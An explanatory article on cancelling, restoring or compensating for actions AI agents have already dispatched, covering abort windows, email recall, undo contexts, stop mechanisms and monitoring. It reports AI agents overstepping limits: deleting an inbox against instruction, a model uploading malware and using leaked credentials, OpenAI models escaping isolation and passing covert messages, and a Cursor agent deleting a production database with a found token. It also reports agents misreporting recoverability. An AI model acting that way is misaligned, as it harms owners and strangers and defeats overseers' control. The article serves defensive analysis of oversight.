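# Recalling actions that AI agents and their subagents have already dispatched

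## What it means to recall an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run code, change a database, send a message or start another program. A wrong date that would only make a chatbot's text wrong may lead an agent to email strangers and leave machines running at its owner's expense. Switching the agent off does not retract the emails or stop the machines. Recalling an action means trying, after the agent has issued it, to cancel it, restore the earlier state or make up for the damage. Success depends largely on the outside service that carries out the action and on how many minutes have passed.

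People increasingly supervise agents in a way that relies on recall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They have moved from checking actions beforehand to stepping in once something looks wrong, when the agent has already dispatched some actions.

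### How an agent acts

The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as an email function with a message and an address. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and executes it, often by passing it to an outside service such as a mail provider or a cloud platform. The service makes the change and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes this as a closed loop of planning, acting, observing and replanning, in which the user regains control only when the task has finished or failed.

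An action's *effect* is the change it makes outside the agent. *Dispatch* is the moment the agent issues the action. The effect may follow within milliseconds or, for a scheduled message, days later. An agent can also start *subagents*, which are agents that each work on part of the task and run the same loop in parallel, making their own tool calls.

Suppose an agent is preparing a product launch for 9 June. It has queued 200 invitation emails with a mail service. It has started a cloud job that renders a promotional video and then uploads it to the public website. It has also started three subagents. The drafting subagent is writing social media posts in a local file, the web subagent is editing the launch page in the company's code repository, and the booking subagent has just reserved a studio for the live broadcast. Then the operator, the person in charge of the agent, learns that the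 launch is on 16 June.

Stopping the main agent ends its loop but stops little of the work it has already dispatched. The mail service has its own copy of the queue and the cloud platform runs the job on its own machines, so both can continue without the agent. The subagents may also keep acting. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that common agent frameworks can pause one branch of a run for human approval while a parallel branch continues to act.

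### Commit points and windows

Khan places the *commit point* at the moment when the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as when it has handed an email over for delivery or sent the request that captures a payment. The operator can cancel only during the *abort window*, the time between dispatch and the commit point. The commit point may come well before anyone feels the effect. For example, an emailed invitation can go unread until the next morning, even though the sender lost control of it when it was handed over for delivery.

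Cloud platforms document this boundary precisely, but it is still easy to miss. In Amazon's AWS Batch service, the *CancelJob* command cancels a job that is still waiting to start. If the job is already starting or running, it carries on, but the command still reports success. An operator who took that response as confirmation would believe the video render had stopped when it was still running. The *TerminateJob* command ends jobs that are starting or running and cancels those that haven't got that far, so it is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which state the job is in. Even a job that hasn't started can be slow to cancel, because if it is pending behind other jobs, AWS cancels it only after those have finished.

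The video job has more than one commit point, because it costs money once it starts and makes the wrong date public once it uploads. An operator who misses the start can still terminate the job before the upload, so it makes more sense to assign an abort window to each effect than to each tool call.

Some effects can be reversed even after the commit point. The *restore window* is the time during which someone can still bring back the earlier state, and its length depends on what people saved before the mistake. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that a file permanently deleted from a local disk with no backup is gone, and that deleting a live server may be just as final if nobody took a snapshot. Claude Code saves snapshots of the files it edits, and Anthropic's documentation puts the default restore window at about 30 days after a session last saved one. After that, the rewind command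 can fail and restore nothing.

### The timing condition

Cancellation works only if

*N* + *S* < *A*

where *N* is the time from dispatch until someone notices the error, *S* is the time the stop needs to take effect at the place where the action commits, and *A* is the abort window.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent dispatched every part of the launch at the same moment, the operator notices the wrong date 12 minutes later, and a stop takes 35 seconds to reach either service. The mail service waits 10 minutes and then sends one email every three seconds. The cloud job queues for 4 minutes and renders for 40 minutes before it uploads.

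The stop then arrives 12 minutes and 35 seconds (755 seconds) after dispatch. Each email has its own abort window. The first leaves at 600 seconds, the 52nd at 753 and the 53rd at 756, so 52 emails have gone out and the operator cancels the other 148. The operator is more than 8 minutes too late to prevent the cloud job from starting, since that window closed at 4 minutes, but still has over half an hour to prevent the upload, whose window closes at minute 44.

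Most of the delay was the time the operator took to notice the problem. An instant stop would have stopped about a dozen more emails, whereas noticing three minutes earlier would have stopped all 52. A mail service that held the batch for 15 minutes instead of 10 would also have stopped all 52, and the company could have chosen that setting in advance without anyone having to act faster.

Real figures exist for both delays, though for a different setting. The system in OpenAI's *Control Room*, which covers the company's own research workloads, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. If noticing takes 30 minutes instead of 12 in the launch example, all 200 emails have gone out, since the last one leaves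 just before minute 20, but the operator can still keep the video off the website. The 35-second figure covers only how long a model takes to stop producing output. A queue already held by an outside mail service has to be cancelled separately, and *S* should be the delay for that cancellation.

With the assumed 12 minutes, the operator has these options left:

| Dispatched action | Cancel | Restore | Compensate | Only acknowledge |
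|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 emails still in the queue | Delete them from the queue | Nothing to restore | Nothing to offset | Nothing |
| 52 emails handed over | Too late | No earlier state to bring back | Send a correction with the right date | Anything recipients did before the correction arrived |
| Cloud job, now rendering | Terminate it before the upload | Delete the unfinished video | Nothing to offset | About eight and a half minutes of computing cost |
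| Drafting subagent | Stop it | Discard or edit the draft | Nothing to offset | Nothing |
| Web subagent | Stop it | Bring back the old page from the repository's history | Nothing to offset, if the page was not yet live | Nothing |
| Booking subagent | Stop it before it books more | No, the studio has accepted | Cancel the booking and pay any fee | The fee |

### Gray's "real" actions

Database researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Their basic unit was the transaction, a group of changes that a system makes either completely or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a transaction by how they must be handled if it fails. *Unprotected* actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo *protected* actions, such as ordinary database updates. *Real* actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or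 an airplane's wings, cannot be undone. Gray illustrates the difference with Theseus, who could use his ball of string to retrace his way out of the Labyrinth but not to bring the Minotaur back to life.

In the launch example, writing the draft posts is an unprotected action, editing the repository is a protected action, and sending an email is a real action once the email has left the queue.

Gray's rule was to defer real actions. The system logs them and performs them only after the rest of the transaction has succeeded. An agent built this way would have held all 200 invitations until the other parts of the launch were ready, giving the operator more time to catch the wrong date.

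Deferral doesn't work for booking the studio, though, because the booking subagent needs the studio's answer before it can continue. Gray saw the same difficulty in the case of a human travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels the trip. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, and the travel agent can't abort it alone. Gray wrote that the transaction concept as it stood "crumbles under this example". The remaining option is *compensation*, a second action that offsets a committed effect without erasing it, such as cancelling the reservation or refunding a charge. Gray proposed that every completed step should return the name and inputs of its own compensating transaction, so that the system would always have a list of what to do if the larger task fell through. If no automatic remedy existed, the compensating step could send a person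 the message "Help, I can't handle this". Database researchers later developed Gray's idea under the name of sagas.

In *Jim Gray at IBM*, a 2008 tribute, Lindsay remarked that real actions can be compensated for even though they cannot be undone. The joking example was a fired missile, for which the compensation is to deduct one from the stock and send apologies. The stock record is then correct, but the damage remains. An *irreversible action* is therefore best defined as one whose effect people can neither undo nor *acceptably* compensate for, and what counts as acceptable is a judgement about the case.

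Published classifications treat sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues, who grade actions by how far an agent can reverse them, count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both classifications are reasonable, depending on what the email says. A correction repairs a wrong launch date fairly well, but it can't undo the disclosure of a salary list sent to the wrong address.

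The disagreement affects how to read Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface appear irreversible. Claude classified each tool call without seeing the whole task, so the 0.8% can't be read as the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. That share could be much higher. If irreversible calls fell at random, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one, though they surely don't fall at random, and many long coding tasks probably contain none.

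### Internal state and the state of the world

Recalling an action can require reversing its effects on the world as well as rewinding the agent. Zhai and colleagues separate an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and accumulated information, from the state of the world. The epistemic state is stored text, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point, and the model will continue as if the later steps had never happened. The state of the world can be restored only as far as the agent's actions can be reversed.

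Claude Code's rewind menu lets the user restore the conversation, the files, or both. According to Anthropic, rewinding does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands, and it usually doesn't reverse edits by subagents. For those edits, the company directs users to the version-control system Git. If the launch agent ran on Claude Code, a rewind would normally remove the wrong date from the conversation but leave the web subagent's version of the page in place. It could not recall the emails.

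An agent's record can also be wrong about the world before anyone rewinds anything. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as though it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Conversely, after a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, it told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got the data back. An agent's statement about whether something is recoverable is therefore weak evidence, and the operator has to check with the service that holds the data.

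Rewinding only the agent can make things worse. Suppose the operator takes the launch agent back to the point before it queued the emails, corrects the date and lets it run again. The agent has no record of the 52 invitations that went out, so it invites all 200 people, and 52 of them receive a second invitation with a different date and no explanation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes how such duplicates generally arise. After a restore, the model writes a slightly different request, and the outside service treats it as new. If the request is a payment, the customer pays twice. The survey's remedy is to record irreversible effects and, on recovery, to replay the recorded result instead of issuing the request again. That record has to survive the rewind, so it must also be stored outside the conversation that the operator is cutting back. Only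 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any rollback mechanism.

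## Sent emails and published files

The launch example treated the 52 invitations that had left the queue as unrecoverable. That is right for most email, but mail providers offer some ways to take a message back. Gmail's Undo Send delays delivery so that the sender can cancel before anyone has read the message. Message recall in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service for organisations, deletes a message from the recipient's mailbox after it has arrived, so the recipient may already have read it.

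### Gmail delays delivery

When someone clicks Send in Gmail, a "Message sent" notice appears with an Undo link, but Gmail has not yet sent the message. It holds the message for an abort window of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, which the user can set, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Clicking Undo during that window brings the message back for editing. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, introduced Undo Send with a fixed five-second hold and warned that it "can't pull back an email that's already gone".

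Leggett noted that Gmail would send the message even if the user closed Gmail or the browser crashed during the five-second countdown. Someone who tries to stop a bad email by closing the program therefore loses time in which they could have clicked Undo.

An AI agent sends mail without clicking Send, so it may not get Gmail's cancellation period. Google runs a server through which agents can search a Gmail account, write drafts, and send, reply to or forward messages. The server has a tool for moving a message to the trash, but none for recalling a sent message. Google doesn't state in the setup guide whether the cancellation period applies to mail that an agent sends, so the safe assumption is that the message can't be cancelled. The server asks the user to approve sensitive actions, such as sending, before it carries them out. An operator who wants both a check before sending and the cancellation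 period can have the agent write a draft, then personally send it from Gmail.

### Exchange deletes delivered copies

To recall a message in Exchange, the sender's Outlook sends a recall message to every recipient. The mail service intercepts it, tries to permanently delete the original from each mailbox, then discards the recall message. According to Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), this works even on messages that recipients have already read or moved to a subfolder, although an administrator can exempt read messages. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the service keeps trying for up to 24 hours.

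Message recall in Exchange Online had no time limit at first. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced a maximum age for recallable messages, which is 365 days by default. Administrators can set it anywhere from 5 minutes to 10 years.

Microsoft puts the average success rate of the new version of message recall at over 90%. The older version ran inside the recipient's copy of Outlook for Windows, which had to be open. Microsoft's 2023 announcement gives the older version's success rate as 40% in one place and about 50% in another. Even so, Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* cites a Microsoft figure of 800,000 people attempting recalls every day. Microsoft based its claim that the new version is more than twice as effective on use inside Microsoft, where conditions for recall are presumably close to ideal.

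Even a 90% success rate is less reassuring when a message has many recipients. If each copy had an independent 90% chance of deletion, the sender would remove every copy of a message to ten people only about 35% of the time, and of a message to 52 people about 0.4% of the time. The success rate also doesn't measure how many recipients never saw the message, since the service can delete messages that people have already read.

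Whether a recall succeeds depends more on the recipient's organisation than on how soon the sender tries it. Until the summer of 2026, recall worked only within a single organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announces recall between organisations that both use Microsoft 365, with a rollout scheduled for mid-August to early September. The feature is off by default, and the receiving organisation has to switch it on and add the sender's organisation to a list of trusted ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out that senders cannot recall messages sent to Gmail or Proton addresses. Most guests at a product launch work for other organisations, so recall would probably have retrieved few of the 52 invitations.

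An agent that checks its own recall could also misread the result. Exchange keeps a message trace, a log of what happened to each message. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that the trace marks a recall message as "Failed" even when the recall succeeded, because the service drops the recall message instead of delivering it. The actual outcome is in a separate detail field.

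### What deletion leaves behind

Recalling an email can restore a mailbox to its earlier state, but it can't undo the recipient having read the message. In 2024, Microsoft added optional notices that tell recipients about a recall, partly because people who had read a message were puzzled when it vanished.

Some copies of an email may survive a recall. Exchange can recall a message that a mailbox forwarded automatically to another mailbox in the same organisation, but not copies forwarded by hand or by an inbox rule, or copies that went outside the organisation. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in searches for evidence.

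Software may also have acted on the message. An inbox rule can forward an email as soon as it arrives, and a recipient's AI agent can read it and reply just as quickly. Suppose a guest's agent reads the invitation with the wrong date, moves a meeting and books a train for 9 June. Deleting the invitation won't reverse either change, and if the agent has saved the date in its notes, it will keep using it. Recall could even make matters worse, because the guest would have a train ticket and no email to explain it. A correction works better for a wrong date because it reaches the people who have already acted on the mistake.

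Recalling a confidential file is worth attempting immediately, because each unread copy the service deletes means one fewer reader. Recall can't undo the disclosure to people who have already opened the file, which is why disclosure can be classed as irreversible in ratings of agents' actions, even when the file is easy to delete.

### A package that stood for an hour

Someone who publishes a file usually does not know who has copied it, and automated systems may make the first copies within minutes. This happened in 2026 during a security test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic had given the model an exercise against a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software.

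According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. These were probably the best-prepared recipients the package could have had, yet one vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database.

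Removing the package prevented further installations from PyPI, but it did not delete the copies on the 15 systems, retrieve the credentials or undo the access to the database. The vendor could replace the stolen credentials to make them useless, but it could do nothing comparable for data that someone had already read. The removal also did not stop the model, which was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

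Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. Anthropic learned of the upload only later, through a review of 141,006 test runs that it began on 23 July, and it started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. If the removal had depended on the agent's operator, the package would have stayed public for much longer than an hour.

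### Undo contexts

Gmail lets senders recall an email for 30 seconds at most, while Exchange allows a year by default but only for some recipients. An agent that uses dozens of services will face dozens of such rules, and its operator is unlikely to remember them all. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that services return these rules with their responses. NaSh is a design for a shell, a program for giving commands to a computer, that accepts instructions in ordinary language.

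Under the proposal, developers would write an undo routine for each operation their service offers. The service would answer every request with an *undo context*, which contains the deadline for undoing the action, any other limits, and the information needed to start the undo. Some services might allow an undo only for a short time. A cloud provider might reverse the action but keep the payment, and some actions would have no undo. The undo context adds time limits and exceptions to Gray's idea of returning a compensating transaction with each step.

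A service that an agent calls will often call other services. Each service would then combine the undo contexts it receives with its own limits and pass the result back to its caller. Gyawali and colleagues suggest combining deadlines by taking the earliest.

Suppose the launch agent asks a press service to publish an announcement. The press service puts it on a website and asks a newsletter service to alert subscribers, and the newsletter service hands the emails to a mail service.

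| Service | Accepts the request | Its own rule | Its own deadline | Deadline it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail service | 9:02 | Holds emails for 10 minutes | 9:12 | 9:12 |
| Newsletter service | 9:01 | Cancels within 30 minutes, but keeps its $40 fee | 9:31 | 9:12 |
| Press service | 9:00 | Withdraws announcements within 24 hours | 9:00 the next day | 9:12 |

The agent learns that it can undo the whole request for $40 until 9:12. If the press service had returned only its own rule, the agent would have believed it had until the next morning. The agent should also leave some margin, because the undo request has to travel down the same chain. If that takes up to 30 seconds, the agent must send the request by 9:11:30.

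Taking the earliest deadline as the combined deadline loses useful information. At 9:20 the emails have gone, but the press service can still take the announcement off the website. An agent that knew only the combined deadline might not try to remove it. Services would do better to return the separate deadlines as well.

A deadline also doesn't indicate how well an undo works. Gmail allows only 30 seconds but prevents delivery, while Exchange allows 365 days but only deletes messages that have already arrived. The undo context can include such limits, but an agent would have to take them into account. All this is future work. NaSh would block calls to outside services unless the user had allowed them.

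### How long to hold an action

A longer hold catches more errors, but it also delays every action that was correct. A simple model shows how much a given delay buys. Assume that people notice errors at a constant rate *r*, so that an error nobody has spotted yet is as likely to come to light in one minute as in the next. Divide a window of length *w* into *n* short steps. The chance of missing the error in every step is (1 − *rw*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rw*) as the steps get shorter. The window therefore catches this share of errors:

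1 − exp(−*rw*)

The launch example assumes that people take 12 minutes on average to notice an error, so *r* is 1/12 per minute. A 30-second window catches 1 − exp(−0.5/12), or about 4% of errors. A 30-minute window catches 1 − exp(−30/12), or about 92%.

The result depends heavily on *r*:

| Average time to notice an error | Caught in 30 seconds | Caught in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 seconds | 98% | Nearly all |
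| 12 minutes | 4% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 0.2% | 12% |

The top row corresponds to Leggett's theory that five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. In this model, five seconds is enough to catch half of all errors if people take an average of about 7.2 seconds to notice them. That average is plausible for someone who has just typed a message and remembers the missing attachment. The lower rows are more realistic for agents, because an agent's operator did not write the message and may not be watching. Gyawali and colleagues expect users of language-model shells to notice some problems only after many further operations, because these users are further removed from what the commands do.

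The stop also takes time. If it takes 35 seconds, as in the launch example, a 30-second window catches nothing, however alert the operator is, while the 30-minute window still catches about 91%.

The model's weakest assumption is that people keep noticing errors at the same rate while an action is on hold. People often notice an error through its effects, such as a guest writing back to ask about the date, but a guest can't reply to an email that hasn't been sent. If half of all errors were noticed only through recipients, the 30-minute window would catch 46% of errors instead of 92%. A hold is therefore of little use unless a person or a program reviews the held actions.

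The delay matters most when an agent needs an answer before it can continue. If it has to send four emails in turn and wait for a reply to each, 30-minute holds add two hours to the task, while 30-second holds add two minutes.

The best length for a hold depends on what an error would cost. Let *p* be the share of messages with an error, *H* the harm from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of each minute's delay. If errors caught in time do no harm, the expected cost per message is *pH* exp(−*rw*) + *cw*. This is lowest at

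*w* = (1/*r*) ln(*pHr*/*c*)

as long as *pHr* is greater than *c*. Otherwise it is cheapest not to hold the message at all.

Suppose 1% of messages contain an error, each minute of delay costs 5 cents, and people again take 12 minutes on average to notice an error. The best hold is then zero if an error costs $50, about 25 minutes if it costs $500, and about 53 minutes if it costs $5,000. A single setting for all of an agent's mail would therefore be a poor choice. It makes more sense to send a note to a colleague immediately and hold invitations to 200 outside guests for half an hour, or to hold all of a task's outgoing effects until someone has checked the whole task.

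## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and stopping a running agent

The simplest way to keep an agent from acting too soon is to tell it to wait for approval. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through a chat app. The agent started deleting emails from her inbox anyway, and the messages she sent from her phone did not stop it.

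### An instruction lost in compaction

Yue had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks and come to trust it with small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that the size of the real inbox triggered *compaction*, during which the agent lost her instruction.

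A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including the user's instructions, the agent's own commands and everything those commands return, which here was the contents of one email after another. When the space runs out, the agent's software compacts the conversation by replacing older parts with a shorter summary. Yue's instruction was one line in a long chat. After compaction, the agent still had the task of cleaning up the inbox, but not the condition that came with it. The test inbox had always been too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there did not reveal the problem.

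Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the agent afterwards saved the rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. The rule is then more likely to be in the model's context, but the model may still not follow it. Limiting the agent's permissions would be safer. An agent needs only read access to suggest which emails to delete, and Yue could have granted it more access after seeing the suggestions.

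### From 6:00 to 6:03 PM

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running one email command after another. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. Another comment was a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

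Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". The agent wrote that it had violated her instruction and that it wouldn't happen again.

Yue had noticed the problem by 6:00, but it took her more than three minutes to stop the agent. Each email command took effect as soon as it ran, which left almost no time to abort it, so stopping the agent could only prevent commands it had not yet issued.

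### Where the mail went

The agent probably moved the emails to the trash rather than deleting them permanently. The comments in its commands refer to trashing mail, and the commands were for Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days. But the comments only describe what the agent meant to do, so they aren't proof. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wiped the inbox, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which dates the incident to 23 February, describes an attempt to delete emails.

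Neither Willison nor Tom's Hardware reports how many messages the agent deleted or whether Yue recovered them. If they were in the trash, she had about a month to move them back, but she would have had to separate them from any mail she had deleted herself.

### Two routes for a stop

An operator can send the agent a message asking it to stop, or send a signal to the software or machine that runs it. The message works only if the model processes it, interprets it correctly and follows it. Yue stopped her agent by killing the processes on her Mac mini, a signal that takes effect regardless of what the model does.

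The message may also arrive late. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the software by default passes a new message to the agent at the next "model boundary", the next time it calls the model, so a message sent during a long command has to wait. Under the *followup* setting, the software holds new messages until the current run has finished. An agent with that setting would have received "STOP OPENCLAW" only after it had finished with the inbox. Yue's screenshot therefore doesn't establish that the model read her messages and ignored them.

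Whether an agent is willing to stop is a separate research question. Research on *safe interruptibility* aims to train agents that don't learn to avoid interruption, and research on *corrigibility* aims for agents that accept correction and shutdown even when these conflict with their current goals. Even a willing agent needs a mechanism that delivers the stop in time, and the same mechanism has to work if the agent is unwilling.

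### OpenClaw's stop phrases

OpenClaw also has stop phrases. If a user sends one as a message on its own, the software aborts the run without leaving the decision to the model. An earlier change to the project's FAQ, *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections*, listed the commands /stop, /abort, /esc and /exit. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw already recognised a plain "stop". She could probably have ended the run from her phone by sending only that word.

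OpenClaw's developers expanded the list almost immediately. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and other variants, along with stop words in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). It also began accepting punctuation after a phrase and treating "do not do that" as a stop. The release notes don't mention Yue, but these additions cover what she wrote at 6:01 and 6:03. The current documentation also lists her 6:02 wording.

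The software still recognizes a stop phrase only when it is the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list of phrases, so the model would receive it as an ordinary message. Reacting to every message containing "stop" would catch that one, but would also abort a run when someone mentioned a bus stop. Yue tried three wordings in three minutes, and another user may try a different one. A stop button in the chat app would be more dependable because users wouldn't have to guess the right words.

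The *interrupt* setting also avoids the guessing, by aborting the current run whenever a new message arrives and then starting a fresh one. With this setting, even Yue's question at 6:00 would have ended the run. But a harmless question would also interrupt the agent's work, and the fresh run could go wrong too.

All Things How warns that OpenClaw ignores even a recognised stop phrase if the sender is not on its list of approved users. It also distinguishes /stop, which ends the agent's current session, from "openclaw gateway stop", which someone types on the host machine to shut down the Gateway, OpenClaw's central program. Subagents run in their own sessions, and OpenClaw has a separate command for killing them.

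Stopping background processes, the programs an agent has started and left running, also requires a separate command. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to ask the agent to run it. If the agent had put its deletion loop in a background script, Yue might have aborted the run and then had to rely on the same agent to stop the script.

Google lets account holders withdraw an app's access to their mail, so she could also have revoked the agent's access there. Doing so should block further email commands even while the agent is still running. This option is worth setting up in advance for any agent that someone supervises by phone, since the operator may be away from the host machine.

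### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI built its halt system, Control Room, to work without the agent's cooperation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, covers the system as part of the company's wider safety measures. OpenAI had tightened those measures after its models escaped their isolated test environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

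A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the halt works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model under test or in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

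Every program has to go through the inference engine to get output from the model, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each of their own programs. This is an advantage because the stop functions in agent frameworks can report a cancellation before the agent's last actions have taken effect.

Control Room also *fails closed*. If it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the inference engine rejects requests until service returns. A model therefore can't avoid being halted by disabling the system. With OpenClaw's stop phrases, by contrast, the run continues if the software doesn't recognise the phrase. Failing closed does mean that a fault in Control Room can interrupt research that was going well. This protection covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

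The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the engine stores permissions temporarily in a cache instead of checking them each time. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. An agent that acts once every two seconds could dispatch 17 or 18 actions in 35 seconds, depending on the timing of the stop order. If permissions expire every 35 seconds and the order comes at a random point in that cycle, the average delay is 17.5 seconds, or about nine actions.

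The number of actions can understate the damage. One search in Yue's screenshot was set to return up to 20 emails. If every action trashed 20 emails, 18 actions would remove 360. The number of agents also matters. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's account, mentions a research project that used 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem. If each agent took one action every two seconds, together they could dispatch about 175,000 actions before the halt took effect, although most of these would presumably be calculations inside an isolated environment.

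The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was training on a search task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports. An agent acting every two seconds could dispatch 4,500 actions in 2.5 hours. When monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, OpenAI now stops the job automatically, without waiting for a person to decide.

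### What a halt leaves running

Control Room cuts off only model output, so scripts that no longer need the model can keep running. The effects of a stop depend on where it acts:

| Way to stop | What carries it out | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | The model | Whatever the model chooses to end | Everything, if the model misses or ignores it |
| OpenClaw stop phrase | The OpenClaw software | The current run | Background processes |
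| Killing all processes on the host | The operating system | The agent and its programs on that machine | Work on other machines |
| Withdrawing access to an account | The outside service | New requests to that account | The agent, and anything the service has already accepted |
| Control Room | OpenAI's inference engine | Model output for the job | Running scripts and tool calls already issued |

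Killing the processes was enough for Yue because her agent was sending its email commands one at a time from her own machine. It would not have been enough in the launch example, because outside services already held the emails and the video job.

Control Room is also a system for research, where OpenAI tries to keep models off the internet entirely. Before a public release, OpenAI lets employees use a model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so more of the model's actions can have effects that last after it stops. At that stage, 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, monitoring and automatic checks. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, generally have to turn on Auto-Review, which flags actions that look risky and sends them back to the employee.

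Even inside a research system, a stopped job can leave behind files that other agents can use. During the July incident, OpenAI's model wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service for storing software packages, to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Stopping one of those agents would have prevented it from writing more messages, but the others could still have read and acted on the ones already there.

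## The PocketOS database deletion and delayed deletes

Yue killed her agent in time to save the email it had not yet reached. Two months later, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's entire production database with a single call, so a stop signal could not have saved any of the data. The company got its data back about two days later because its cloud provider still had a copy.

### One call on a Friday afternoon

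PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a *volume*, a virtual disk, hosted by the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the deletion of the database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes, it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a key that lets software send instructions to a service on someone's behalf. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send Railway one *volumeDelete* request, and Railway's API deleted the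 volume without requiring confirmation. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the volume did hold the production database. The agent also had rules against destructive commands. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

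Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though some reports imply Saturday 25 April. Crane posted his account on that Saturday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. In it he places the deletion "yesterday afternoon", on a Friday, and the day after 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. However, Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, and Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, calls Monday two days after it. Both seem to have counted from the date of Crane's post.

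The widely reported 30-hour outage is also misleading. Thirty hours is roughly how long Crane had been waiting, when he wrote the post, for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again by then on the three-month-old backup. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the missing three months of data were restored only after about two days.

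### How delayed deletion works

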